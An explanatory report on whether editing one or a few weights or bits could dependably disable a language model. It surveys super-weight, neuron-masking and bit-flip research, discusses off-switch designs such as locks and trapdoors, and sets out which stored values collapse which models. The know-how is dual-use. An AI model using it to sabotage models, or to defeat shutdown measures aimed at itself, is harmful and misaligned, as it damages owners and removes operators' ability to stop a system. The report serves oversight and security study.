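# Could a tiny deliberate weight edit serve as a dependable way to disable an AI model?

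## Model weights and what a dependable off-switch must do

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. These models differ from one another almost entirely in their weights, also called parameters. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine what the model computes. The surrounding code is short by comparison and often public, so copying the weights amounts to copying the model, and ruining them ruins it.

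*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing a single weight can leave a model unable to produce coherent text. People might be able to use this sensitivity to disable a model with a weight edit, which is a deliberate change to one or a few stored weights, made without retraining the model. If one edit worked dependably, an operator who had lost confidence in a system could stop it very quickly and with few resources. The main difficulty is making the edit dependable, and what that requires depends on how the model computes and who holds copies of it.

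### From weights to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or chunks of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual number of layers at 12 to more than 100; the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models has 126. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

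A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They differ with every input, while the weights stay the same for every user. An edit to the weights therefore has no effect until the model runs, and it works only through the activations it changes.

Each layer of a transformer, the design behind current language models, has two parts. In the attention part, the model scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and mixes in information from them accordingly. The feed-forward part then handles each token separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe it as two matrices, or rectangular tables of weights, with a simple nonlinear function between them. Multiplying by the first matrix stretches the token's vector into a longer one. Multiplying by the second, the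 down projection, brings the result back to the original length. (Many recent models add a third matrix alongside the first, but the down projection still comes last.) If x is the token's vector after attention, W1 the first matrix, W2 the down projection and g the nonlinear function, the layer computes

new x = x + g(x · W1) · W2

The layer adds its result to x instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), it is the only channel through which components communicate across layers, and its state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added. A signal that enters at one layer therefore carries on to all later layers, where other components can transform or amplify it (*From Detection to Refusal*, 2026).

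Each weight in a down projection links one entry of the long intermediate vector to one entry of the main data stream, and contributes the weight times the activation. Llama-7B, a Meta model from 2023, has about 45 million weights in each down projection, and most of the products are so small that losing one makes no visible difference. But if the weight and the activation are both unusually large, their product can be far larger than everything around it, and it stays in the stream through every remaining layer. Current models also rescale the stream before each attention and feed-forward part. The scaling factor depends on all the entries, so one enormous entry shrinks the others. Changing one number in an early layer can therefore disturb the whole computation.

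### How computers store the numbers

Most leading language models keep their weights in a 16-bit format called BF16, as *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports, and *KVSeal* (2026) describes the format as common for activations too. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent and seven give a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

The seven fraction bits give only two to three decimal digits of precision (pi becomes 3.140625), while the eight exponent bits allow values up to about 3.39 × 10^38. Some of the sixteen bits matter much more than others, because changing one fraction bit moves a number by at most half its value, while changing one exponent bit can multiply it by 2^128.

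A result too large for the format overflows, and the hardware records it as infinity. Further arithmetic on infinity typically produces "not a number", an invalid value that spreads to whatever the model computes from it. Katz, Alon and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor*, traced this process in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The invalid values passed through the remaining layers and reached the scores from which the model picks its next token. The outcome then depended on how the software picked tokens. If it picked them at random according to their probabilities, it stopped with an error because it could not draw from an invalid distribution. If it always took the highest-scoring token, it kept running, and Llama 3 printed only exclamation marks.

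### Where the copies are

An off-switch has to deal with copies of a model, and three situations call for separate treatment.

In the simplest case, the operator holds every copy and customers reach the model over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting the rate of use, revoking access and discontinuing the model among the things a developer can do from this position. A weight edit would have to improve on stopping the program and deleting the files. Even here there is rarely only one copy. The same weights may be in the memory of many machines and in several backups, and editing a file on disk does not change a copy that is already running.

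Authorised copies may also run on customers' own machines. Google announced that it would offer its Gemini models on customers' premises (Shirodkar, 2025), and the cloud company Cirrascale offers them for air-gapped sites, which are fully cut off from outside networks. The developer can't send a command to such a site over the internet, so either someone there has to act or the safeguard has to work on its own. The developer may still keep some control over the weights. In a design from the chip maker NVIDIA, the weights arrive encrypted, and an automatic check called attestation verifies the hardware and software in the customer's machine.

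Finally, copies may have left the developer's control through release or theft. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then use and modify it without the developer's oversight. The developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies. It cannot withdraw stolen ones either, and it may not know they exist. Fireworks AI, an American start-up, discovered misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October 2026 and at first reported no sign of access to customers' models. Intruders got into its development machines on 24 October, and on 10 November the company confirmed that they had reached incomplete model weights belonging to some customers, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. Incomplete weights may not make a working model, but the delay shows how late a developer can learn that it needs an off-switch.

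An authorised copy can also become uncontrolled. In early 2024, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models (VentureBeat, *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*). The leaked version carried a watermark, which can help to trace a leak but cannot stop the model from running. It was also quantized. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 16, which saves memory but slightly reduces accuracy. Because it rounds the weights, a safeguard that depends on their exact values may stop working.

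The kind of switch that is possible depends on where the copies are. To edit a weight when the need arises, someone must be able to write to that copy. An operator can do that on its own machines and perhaps, with cooperation, on a customer's, but nobody can do it to a file on a stranger's computer. For released or stolen copies, only a device built in beforehand can help, because it travels with the weights. One such device is a model lock, which changes the weights so that the model is useless until a secret key restores it. Another is a trapdoor, which alters the weights so that the model works normally but halts on chosen inputs, as in the work of Katz and colleagues. A related proposal, *Self-Destructive Language Models*, trains models so that their performance collapses when someone trains them further on harmful data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists Deep-Lock, a key-based scheme for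 protecting parameters, among the promising directions for open-weight models, but calls the whole group "early-stage and technically demanding".

### What "dependable" requires

A dependable off-switch must stop the model completely, work on every model, reach every copy and be hard to undo. Only an authorized person should be able to trigger it, and it should not affect the model until then. A method can do very well on one of these requirements and fail badly on another.

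Researchers usually measure damage to a model in two ways, but neither shows that the program has stopped running. A machine that prints exclamation marks still uses electricity and may still be connected to other systems. The first measure, perplexity, reflects how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always split its probability evenly among k tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of k. Yu and colleagues measured 5.67 for the intact Llama-7B on a standard set of Wikipedia text. The second measure compares the model's score on a test with chance level, the score expected from random guessing, such as 25% on questions with four choices or 50% with two. A model at chance has lost the ability that the test measures, though it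 may keep others.

Generality is harder to judge because models differ in design. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them, such as 8 out of 256. Damage inside one expert directly affects only the tokens sent there. Such a model may still have parts that every token passes through. In DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, the first three layers are ordinary and the other 58 use experts, according to Barolo. A result from one family of models is therefore weak evidence about another, and a switch that someone must rediscover for each new model is much less useful than one that works on all of them.

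Even an edit that works perfectly must reach every copy of the weights to disable the model, because a single missed backup can be used to make more working copies.

How hard the edit is to undo depends on who is trying. Anyone with a record of the old value can write it back, and anyone with an untouched copy of the model can use that instead. Someone who has only the edited model can still try fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on new data. A low-compute form called LoRA leaves the original matrix alone and trains a small structured update to add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has nearly 17 million weights, an update of a common size needs only about 65,000 trained numbers, yet it can shift every entry. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it holds against someone who has the weights and wants to change them. *International AI Safety Report 2026*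 (2026) finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, with fine-tuning among the methods. Those safeguards mostly aim to make a model refuse harmful requests, and only experiments can show whether a model that has stopped working is harder or easier to repair.

A weight edit is fast, which makes it as attractive to an intruder as to the model's owner. Katz and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers degraded neural networks by changing small, carefully selected sets of bits. An off-switch of this kind is therefore also a vulnerability unless something like a secret key restricts its use to the owner.

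Finally, the switch must not interfere with the model's normal use. An edit has no effect until someone makes it, but a lock or trapdoor is always present, so it must not degrade the model's performance or trigger on harmless requests. A hospital whose software halted over a harmless question would have good reason to want the switch removed.

Researchers have drawn three lessons from models' sensitivity to small weight changes. Some would use it to build locks or trapdoors into the weights before releasing a model. Others regard it as a defect to remove, because whatever lets an owner break a model easily also lets an attacker do so. A third group thinks developers should disable models by controlling access, keys and hardware, or by other means that don't rely on the weights. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the effect holds across models and whether someone can restore a disabled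 model.

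## Single weights whose removal makes a language model incoherent

The main evidence that one number can disable a language model comes from research on compression. Engineers who store models with fewer bits have trouble with outliers, the few weights and activations that are far larger than the rest, because the rounding has to cover the whole range of values. Earlier studies had found that the largest 0.01% or so of a model's weights matter a great deal to its quality, which is still hundreds of thousands of numbers in a model with billions of weights. Yu and colleagues, working at Apple and the University of Notre Dame, narrowed this down much further in a paper posted in November 2024 and revised in July 2025. In each model they examined, they found between one and six weights that the model could not function without, which they call super weights.

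### Removing one weight from Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues set one of the billions of weights in Llama-7B to zero, and the model wrote gibberish when asked to continue a sentence. Its average score on seven standard zero-shot tests, which include no worked examples, fell from 70.11% to 35.14%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would make the next token as hard to predict.

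They then kept the super weight and instead removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some larger than the super weight. The average score fell by about one point, to 69.22%, and perplexity rose only to 6.08, so a large weight is not necessarily indispensable.

The table gives the score on each test, in percent. The fourth column is from a follow-up experiment described later in this section. Chance levels are approximate.

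| Test | Intact | Super weight removed | Removed, super activation restored | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 41.81 | 19.80 | 26.60 | 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 75.29 | 39.60 | 54.63 | 25 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 56.93 | 30.68 | 56.93 | 25 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) | 73.51 | 0.52 | 12.79 | near 0 |
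| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 78.67 | 59.90 | 67.95 | 50 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.60 | 39.40 | 61.70 | 25 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 70.01 | 56.12 | 70.01 | 50 |
| Average | 70.11 | 35.14 | 50.09 | 29 |

The damaged model's accuracy stayed several points above chance on average, and well above it on ARC-Easy and SciQ, so Yu and colleagues' description of it as guessing is close but not quite right. I don't think these scores mean the model is still usable, because of how the tests work.

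On six of the seven tests, the evaluation software compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed answers, and a model that can no longer write a sentence may still give the right answer a slightly higher probability. LAMBADA requires the model to produce the missing word itself, which is much closer to what a deployed system does, and there the score fell to half a percent. The two kinds of measurement can diverge widely. In a replication reported in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026), OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, still scored 60.5% on ARC-Easy while its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold.

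Yu and colleagues found super weights in nine models: three sizes of Llama, two of Llama 2, two of OLMo, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini has six, OLMo-7B has four, and the others have three or fewer. All of these weights are in down projections, mostly in early layers. In two fine-tuned chat models, the super weights were in the same positions as in the models those were fine-tuned from, so an operator might not have to search again after each round of fine-tuning.

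The kind of edit also matters. When the researchers multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3, modest increases slightly improved performance, raising Llama-7B's average from 70.12% to 70.51%. The model collapses when the weight is removed, so an edit that only changes the weight's value may not disable the model.

### How one number affects the whole model

The chain of events starts inside an early feed-forward part, just before the down projection. For one token, usually the first in the text, the long intermediate vector contains an unusually large entry. The down projection then computes each entry of its output as a sum of products:

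Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_jk

Here X_ik is entry k of the intermediate vector for token i, and W_jk is the weight that connects that entry to output j. In Llama-7B the sum has about 11,000 terms. Because some are positive and others negative, they largely cancel, but where the large entry meets the super weight, one product is bigger than all the rest together:

Y_ij ≈ X_ik · W_jk

With made-up numbers, 11,000 products of about 0.01 with random signs add up to roughly 1, while a single weight of 2 multiplied by an activation of 200 adds 400.

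Yu and colleagues call the resulting value a super activation. Earlier in 2024, other researchers had reported that such values appear in the same place whatever the prompt, but had not explained where they came from. To check that the super weight was the cause, Yu's group removed it. The super activation shrank by 75%, so the remaining quarter must have some other source.

The residual stream then carries the super activation forward, and Yu and colleagues report that it stays the same size through all the later layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) corrects this slightly. In the Llama and Qwen models it traces, one or two early blocks create the spike, and the middle blocks add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks add an almost equal value with the opposite sign, which cancels the spike before the model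 picks a token.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the large entry, or spike. Sun and colleagues treat the feed-forward part as an amplifier whose output grows with the square of how closely the input lines up with one direction. Their derivation assumes that the nonlinear function in the middle barely changes its input. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that assumption roughly true in only one of six models. They trace the spike to a single entry of the feed-forward part's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, that entry averages about 8.8 for the tokens that spike, and the output reaches about 400. When they fed in random numbers, the spike appeared if they moved the largest number into that entry, but not if they moved it into the other entries they tried. Both groups agree that the output grows with the square of the trigger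 and that large values in the down projection shape the spike, which fits the earlier finding about super weights.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions towards stopwords, the very common words and punctuation marks that fit almost anywhere. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at only 9.0%. Averaged over 500 prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold, while words that carry meaning became less likely. Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight normally suppresses stopwords.

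It is less clear why a missing spike on one token should do this to all the others. Qiu proposes in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that outliers work with a model's normalization steps to set the scale of everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vector has 4,096 entries, all of size 1 except for one of size 400. Normalization divides every entry by the root mean square, which is about 6.3. If the spike shrinks by 75%, to 100, the divisor falls to about 1.9, and the ordinary entries come out more than three times as large as before. The later layers' weights are not suited to values that large. Sun and colleagues add that normalization turns a spiking token into nearly the same vector in every text, so it works like a built-in constant. Other tokens can pick up that constant through attention.

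The link between super weights and attention needs more research. In many models, later tokens give the first token far more attention than its meaning would justify, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. Yu and colleagues suspected that removing a super weight would destroy the sinks, but the sinks remained. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reports that attention to the first token fell after a similar edit to a mixture-of-experts model.

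### Putting the super activation back

If the super weight mattered only because it creates the super activation, then restoring the activation should repair the model. Yu and colleagues tested this directly. They removed the weight, put the super activation back by hand in the layer where it first appears, and ran the seven tests again. The average rose from 35.14% to 50.09%, so the share of the loss they recovered was

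(50.09 − 35.14) / (70.11 − 35.14) = 14.95 / 34.97 ≈ 43%

(Their text gives 49.94% and a recovery of 42%, but the seven scores in their table average 50.09%.)

Even the 43% figure may be too high. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the restored scores match the intact model's to the second decimal place, while on each of the other five tests the model recovered at most 43% of its loss. Those two tests may depend only on the super activation, or their scores may have been copied into the wrong row. Without them, the recovery is about 31%.

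The restoration looks less effective when measured by perplexity, which fell from 1,211 to 721, against 5.67 for the intact model. Perplexity is an exponential, so it is fairer to compare logarithms, and on that scale the restoration undid only about a tenth of the damage. The patched model still scored only 12.79% on LAMBADA, a test of supplying a missing word, against 73.51% originally.

The super activation therefore explains only part of the effect, probably because the super weight acts on every token, while the experiment restored its effect only where the spike occurs. This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to disable a model with the edit, since restoring the super activation alone leaves the model badly impaired. However, the experiment doesn't show whether the damage would withstand a more determined repair. *Superweight Surgery* reports recovering around 93% of the lost performance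 in OLMo-1B with a small trained patch.

### Silencing a few neurons

Qin, Yu (a different Yu) and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked a similar question about neurons. A neuron here is one entry in the vector that a matrix produces, and masking it means holding that entry at zero while the model runs. Masking a neuron changes more than zeroing a weight does, because it cancels the effect of all the weights that feed the neuron, usually thousands.

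They searched 21 models from five families, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. For each model, they first added random noise to the input many times and ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they masked neurons one after another from the top of the ranking until perplexity had risen tenfold.

Between 3 and 10 neurons were enough for 15 of the 21 models, and the other six needed between 11 and 45. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, needed only three, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 10 to 22,400. Llama-3.3-70B needed seven, and its perplexity rose from 5.4 to 3.9 million. A model that gave every token in Llama 3's vocabulary the same probability would score about 128,000, so the damaged model must have been confidently wrong.

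Some models broke less completely. Qin and colleagues had to mask 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to raise its perplexity at least tenfold, from 7.4 to 101, and masking as many as 1,000 did not raise it a hundredfold. A tenfold rise is a loose definition of collapse, and their summary that masking 3 to 10 neurons completely destroys language ability overstates what happened in the most resistant models.

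On the three models of about 70 billion weights, the researchers also ran seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions. Every score dropped to zero. Random guessing would earn about 10% on one of the tests and 25% on another, so the models had stopped giving recognisable answers. Asked simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, two of them responded with rows of backslashes and the third produced a jumble of symbols and Chinese characters.

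Qin and colleagues argue that masking neurons is more destructive than removing super weights, which they say only reduces accuracy. The comparison is unfair because Yu's group mostly scored its model on fixed options, where even a broken model gets some answers right, while Qin's group required written answers, often in a strict format. Qin's group also scored coding by whether a response contained code, even if the code didn't work, and mathematical word problems by signs of reasoning instead of correct answers. The zeros on these tests are therefore good evidence of incoherence, but the intact models' scores are not comparable with published ones.

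The most useful finding for a switch is the threshold. In Llama-3.2-1B, the search found four critical neurons. Qin and colleagues masked every possible combination of them:

- With nothing masked, perplexity was 17.9.
- With any one masked, it was at most 18.5.
- With any three masked, it was at most 24.9.
- With all four masked, it was about 1.6 million.

Llama-3.2-3B behaved similarly, staying at or below 30.2 with three masked and jumping to about 387,000 with four. In a 70-billion-weight model, masking two of three critical neurons still left "Paris" as the top answer for the capital of France, with a probability of 46%. Masking the third cut that to 0.0005%. An edit that misses one part of such a group would leave the model working, and a quick test would not show how close it was to failing.

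Weakening the neurons also had a threshold effect. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the critical activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, but cutting them to 30% of their normal size raised it to about 2,200. Reversing their sign at full strength did much less damage, raising perplexity to 26. This fits the rescaling explanation, since normalization depends on the squares of the entries, which are the same for either sign. But Qin and colleagues report that normalization values in three smaller models did not change at all after masking. That would count against the explanation, although a change of exactly zero in every model is odd when the output changed so much.

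Several checks support the basic result. The collapse was almost identical in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic and produced no invalid numbers, so it does not depend on overflow. Only certain parts of the models were vulnerable, mainly down projections in the first and last layers, whereas masking the 1,000 top-ranked attention neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity only to 24.4. In one model, the choice of text did not affect which neurons were identified, as 16 passages in five languages all led to the same three. Masking the seven neurons identified in Llama-3.3-70B also disabled the earlier 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1.

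A second group, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), reached a similar result with some newer models in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They looked for neurons that stay highly active across different kinds of task. Masking 126 of them in Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model, reduced its scores on four tests to zero. Yet its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.7 to 23.7, too small an increase to meet Qin's tenfold criterion. In OLMo-7B, the opposite happened, as perplexity became far worse but the multiple-choice score was still respectable. Anyone testing a switch would need to measure both perplexity and test scores, and also read what the model writes.

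The number of neurons that need to be masked depends heavily on how researchers search for them. Ji and colleagues masked 90 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Qin's group needed only five in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model of the same size. The groups also count neurons differently. One counts more than 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-weight model, and the other counts about 1.2 million in an 8-billion-weight model, so their claims about masking a tiny fraction of neurons are hard to compare.

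Most of these results come from older models. Llama-7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and most of the models in Qin's study date from 2024. All of them are open-weight, and most are dense, meaning that every token passes through every weight. Many of the strongest recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead, and the single-weight result looks less secure for them. When Wesel zeroed the weights most likely to be super weights in several such models, all but one still wrote coherent text.

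## Bit flips that collapse a language model

A bit flip changes one binary digit of a stored weight from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Setting a weight to zero can change many of its bits, but a single flip can change the weight's value by much more. Most research on bit flips comes from computer security, where the concern is that outsiders could cause them by disturbing a computer's memory. The results also matter for an off-switch, because an owner could make the same change by editing a file. They cover newer models than the work on super weights did, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and models that store their weights as 8-bit integers.

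### How far one bit can move a weight

BF16 stores 0.5 with a sign bit of 0, an exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. The effect of a flip depends on which bit changes.

| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2^−65, about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
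| Last fraction bit | 0.50390625 |

According to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), flipping any exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^p), where p is the bit's position, counting from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest. Flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit, and each step up squares it.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all of a typical model's weights, so flipping it makes them enormous. After the flip, a weight that was 0.5 overflows when multiplied by an activation of only 2. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinite or invalid immediately. Flipping the second exponent bit of 0.5 instead shrinks it almost to zero, so one flipped bit can remove a super weight about as well as setting it to zero.

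An 8-bit model limits the damage. It stores each weight as a whole number q and multiplies it by a scale that a group of weights shares:

weight = scale × q, where q = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + … + 2·b1 + b0

Here b7 to b0 are the eight stored bits. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale equal to the largest weight in the matrix divided by 127. If that weight is 1, the model stores 0.5 as 64. Flipping the top bit turns it into −64, or about −0.5, and flipping the last bit turns it into 65, or about 0.51. No flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps, which is just over the size of the largest weight, so a tiny weight can become one of the largest in its matrix but cannot reach 10^38.

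A bounded change can still be disastrous if it happens in the wrong place. When a weight changes, the output of its matrix changes by

change in output = activation × change in weight

so an unusually large activation magnifies the error. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, traced several collapses of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, to single flipped bits. The affected weights all multiplied the same activation, which reached about 6 while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same flip therefore did about thirty times more damage there than it would have done next door. When the researchers spread large activations across many entries, in a way that barely altered the intact models' behaviour, random flips stopped causing collapses in all four models they tested, which supports this explanation. The super activations of the previous section are extreme cases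 of the same thing.

### From image classifiers to language models

In 2019, Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues published a bit-flip attack on image classifiers. According to *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025), such attacks could push a classifier with millions of weights towards random guessing, but they typically needed tens of carefully chosen flips. Language models seemed likely to be sturdier because they have hundreds of times more weights, and an early test supported this. After 500 flips, Qwen-1.8B still scored 94% on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative. However, those flips changed only sign bits, so they could not increase the magnitude of any weight.

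In *AttentionBreaker*, Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) found that a model can be far more fragile. Flipping three bits in an 8-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct cut its score on MMLU, a four-choice test covering 57 subjects, from 67.3% to 0% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of 100,000.

Guo and colleagues reduced the number of flips to one. They also required the altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. In a layer whose weights run from −1 to 1, 0.5 could become −0.5 but not 10^38. Attackers would want this restriction because a huge weight is easy to detect and may crash the program. An owner has no reason to hide an off-switch and might welcome a crash, but the result still shows that a single flip can ruin a model without creating a huge weight.

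The researchers tested seven models with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion weights. In BF16, one flip took every model to 0% on both MMLU and SST-2. When they could alter only the 8-bit weights, one flip pushed the score below chance in 11 of 14 cases. Gemma-3-12B was the most resistant, still scoring 43% on SST-2 after seven flips. But 8-bit models usually keep a few parts in BF16, such as the normalization weights. When the researchers could alter those too, one flip was enough in every case.

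An owner who wanted to disable a model would have many bits to choose from. Of the 100 candidates the researchers tried for each BF16 model and test, between 7 and 62 were each enough to collapse the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of these were in one matrix, but the researchers found 18 more elsewhere when they left that matrix alone. The exact scores are less certain, since each comes from only 100 questions and is the best result of three runs.

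*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted as *Ghosting Your LLM*) presents a method for choosing bit flips without gradients, which measure how the model's error responds to each weight, or examples of the task to be disrupted. Earlier methods used both. The flips, chosen with ordinary public text, damaged performance on all eight tests. This suggests that the weakness belongs to the model rather than to a particular task, so an owner would not need a separate flip for each use.

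The table gives some of the MMLU results, in percent.

| Source | Model | Format | Flips | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 8-bit | 3 | 67.3 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | BF16 | 1 | 68 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | BF16 | 1 | 77 | 0 |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 8-bit | 1 | 79 | 8 |
| Guo and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 8-bit | 5 | 64 | 4 |
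| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 16-bit | 1 | 52.0 | 23.2 |
| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 16-bit | 1 | 62.2 | 22.9 |
| Almalky and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 4-bit | 1 | 57.3 | 22.9 |
| Almalky and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 8-bit | 6 | 72.7 | 26.6 |

### Why some broken models score 0% and others 25%

On a four-choice test, a model that always answers "A" scores about 25%, the same as one that guesses. A score of 0%, which researchers saw when they masked neurons, suggests that the model has stopped giving valid answers. The probability of guessing wrong 100 times in a row is 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Guo and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so they marked a blank line or a stray symbol as wrong.

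The scores of 23% to 27% from Almalky and colleagues may reflect much the same damage, though they look milder. If the researchers compared only the probabilities of the four answer letters, as in most of the super-weight tests, even a ruined model would get about a quarter of the questions right. Four of the damaged models scored exactly 22.9%, and one scored 25.5% in two different formats, as would happen if they favoured the same letter on every question.

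Wang and colleagues help settle the matter because they recorded both the model's accuracy and what it would have written. They used the *AttentionBreaker* method to choose 64 bits in Llama-2-7B and flipped them one at a time. For 60 of the 64, the model's most likely output on at least 90% of the questions was not one of the four answer letters, but often a line break or a blank. Yet for 63 of the 64, accuracy stayed above half its original 47.1%, or about 23.5%. Both results can be true only if the accuracy figure ignores every output except the four letters. Nearly all of these broken models would therefore score close to 25% if the test compares only the four letters, and at most 10% if it grades the model's most likely output.

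When the researchers chose bits by another method, Llama-2-7B nearly always answered with a letter, but 18 of the 64 flips made it give the same answer to more than half the questions, usually "A". Such a flip would make a poor off-switch, because any software that relied on the model would accept the answers as valid.

A model can score 0% on a test without losing everything it knew. Guo and colleagues applied bit flips that had ruined two models' MMLU performance, then ran the models on other tests. Both scored 0% on SST-2 and on mathematical word problems, but on ARC-Easy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still scored 32% and Qwen3-8B 41%. Chance is 25%, so some of what the models had learned still affected their choices, even though they could no longer give usable answers elsewhere.

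### Random flips and chosen flips

Few of a language model's bits can collapse it when flipped, at least in 8-bit models. Liu and Chen ran 1,000 trials on each of four models, flipping a random 0.03% of the weight bits each time. In Llama-2-7B, that meant about 15.5 million flips per trial, and perplexity rose above 100 in only one trial. In Qwen2.5-7B, it did so in 3.4% of trials. When the researchers chose which bits to flip, between 2 and 18 flips raised perplexity above 100 in all eight models they tested.

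These rates allow a rough estimate of the number of critical bits. Each model had about 52 billion weight bits in the experiment. If a single bit caused each failure, as in the collapses that Liu and Chen traced in OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B would have about three critical bits and Qwen2.5-7B about 115. The Llama estimate is based on one failed trial, so it could easily be several times too low or too high.

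Wang and colleagues found at least 61 bits in Llama-2-7B that each raised perplexity above 1,000, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Chen's figure of three. The difference probably comes from how the weights were stored. Wang and colleagues used one scale for all the weights in a matrix, so a flip could make a small weight as large as the largest in the whole matrix. Liu and Chen shared a scale only among weights that fed the same output, which usually limits a flipped weight to a smaller size. Two 8-bit copies of the same model can therefore differ in how easily they break, and an owner could not assume that a flip that worked on one would work on the other.

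Random flips are more dangerous in floating-point formats than in integer formats. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) made one random flip per trial in three models stored in float16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range than BF16. Flips in weights lowered the three models' average score by at most 5 percentage points on any of 13 tests, though such averages can obscure a few severe failures among many harmless flips. The bit's position made a large difference. In trials that flipped bits in activations instead of weights, flipping the top exponent bit lowered Phi-3.5-mini's score on a yes-or-no test from 84% to about 63%, while flipping other bits left it above 80%. The researchers found BF16 the most fragile of the formats they compared and integers the most robust.

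Ko and colleagues tested random flips of only the top exponent bit in BF16. Llama-3.2-1B dropped to near chance in 10 of 100 trials with an average of 1.5 flips per trial, and in 1 of 100 with an average of 0.15. Both results amount to about one collapse per 15 flips, so most flips did not collapse the model, but the risk was not negligible. The flips could land on activations as well as weights, and activations outnumbered weights by about 156 to 1. The rate for weights alone could well be higher, because a damaged weight affects every token that passes through it.

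The effect of a flip also depends on the model's design. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a mixture-of-experts model from the same series. A random weight flip lowered the ordinary model's score on the yes-or-no test by 2.3 points and the mixture-of-experts model's score by 1.5. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tests, so many flips landed in weights that the model wasn't using. The router, the small component that sends tokens to experts, was much more sensitive. But damage there may not stop the model. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips in mixture-of-experts models that make them generate text endlessly, which would increase the machine's workload.

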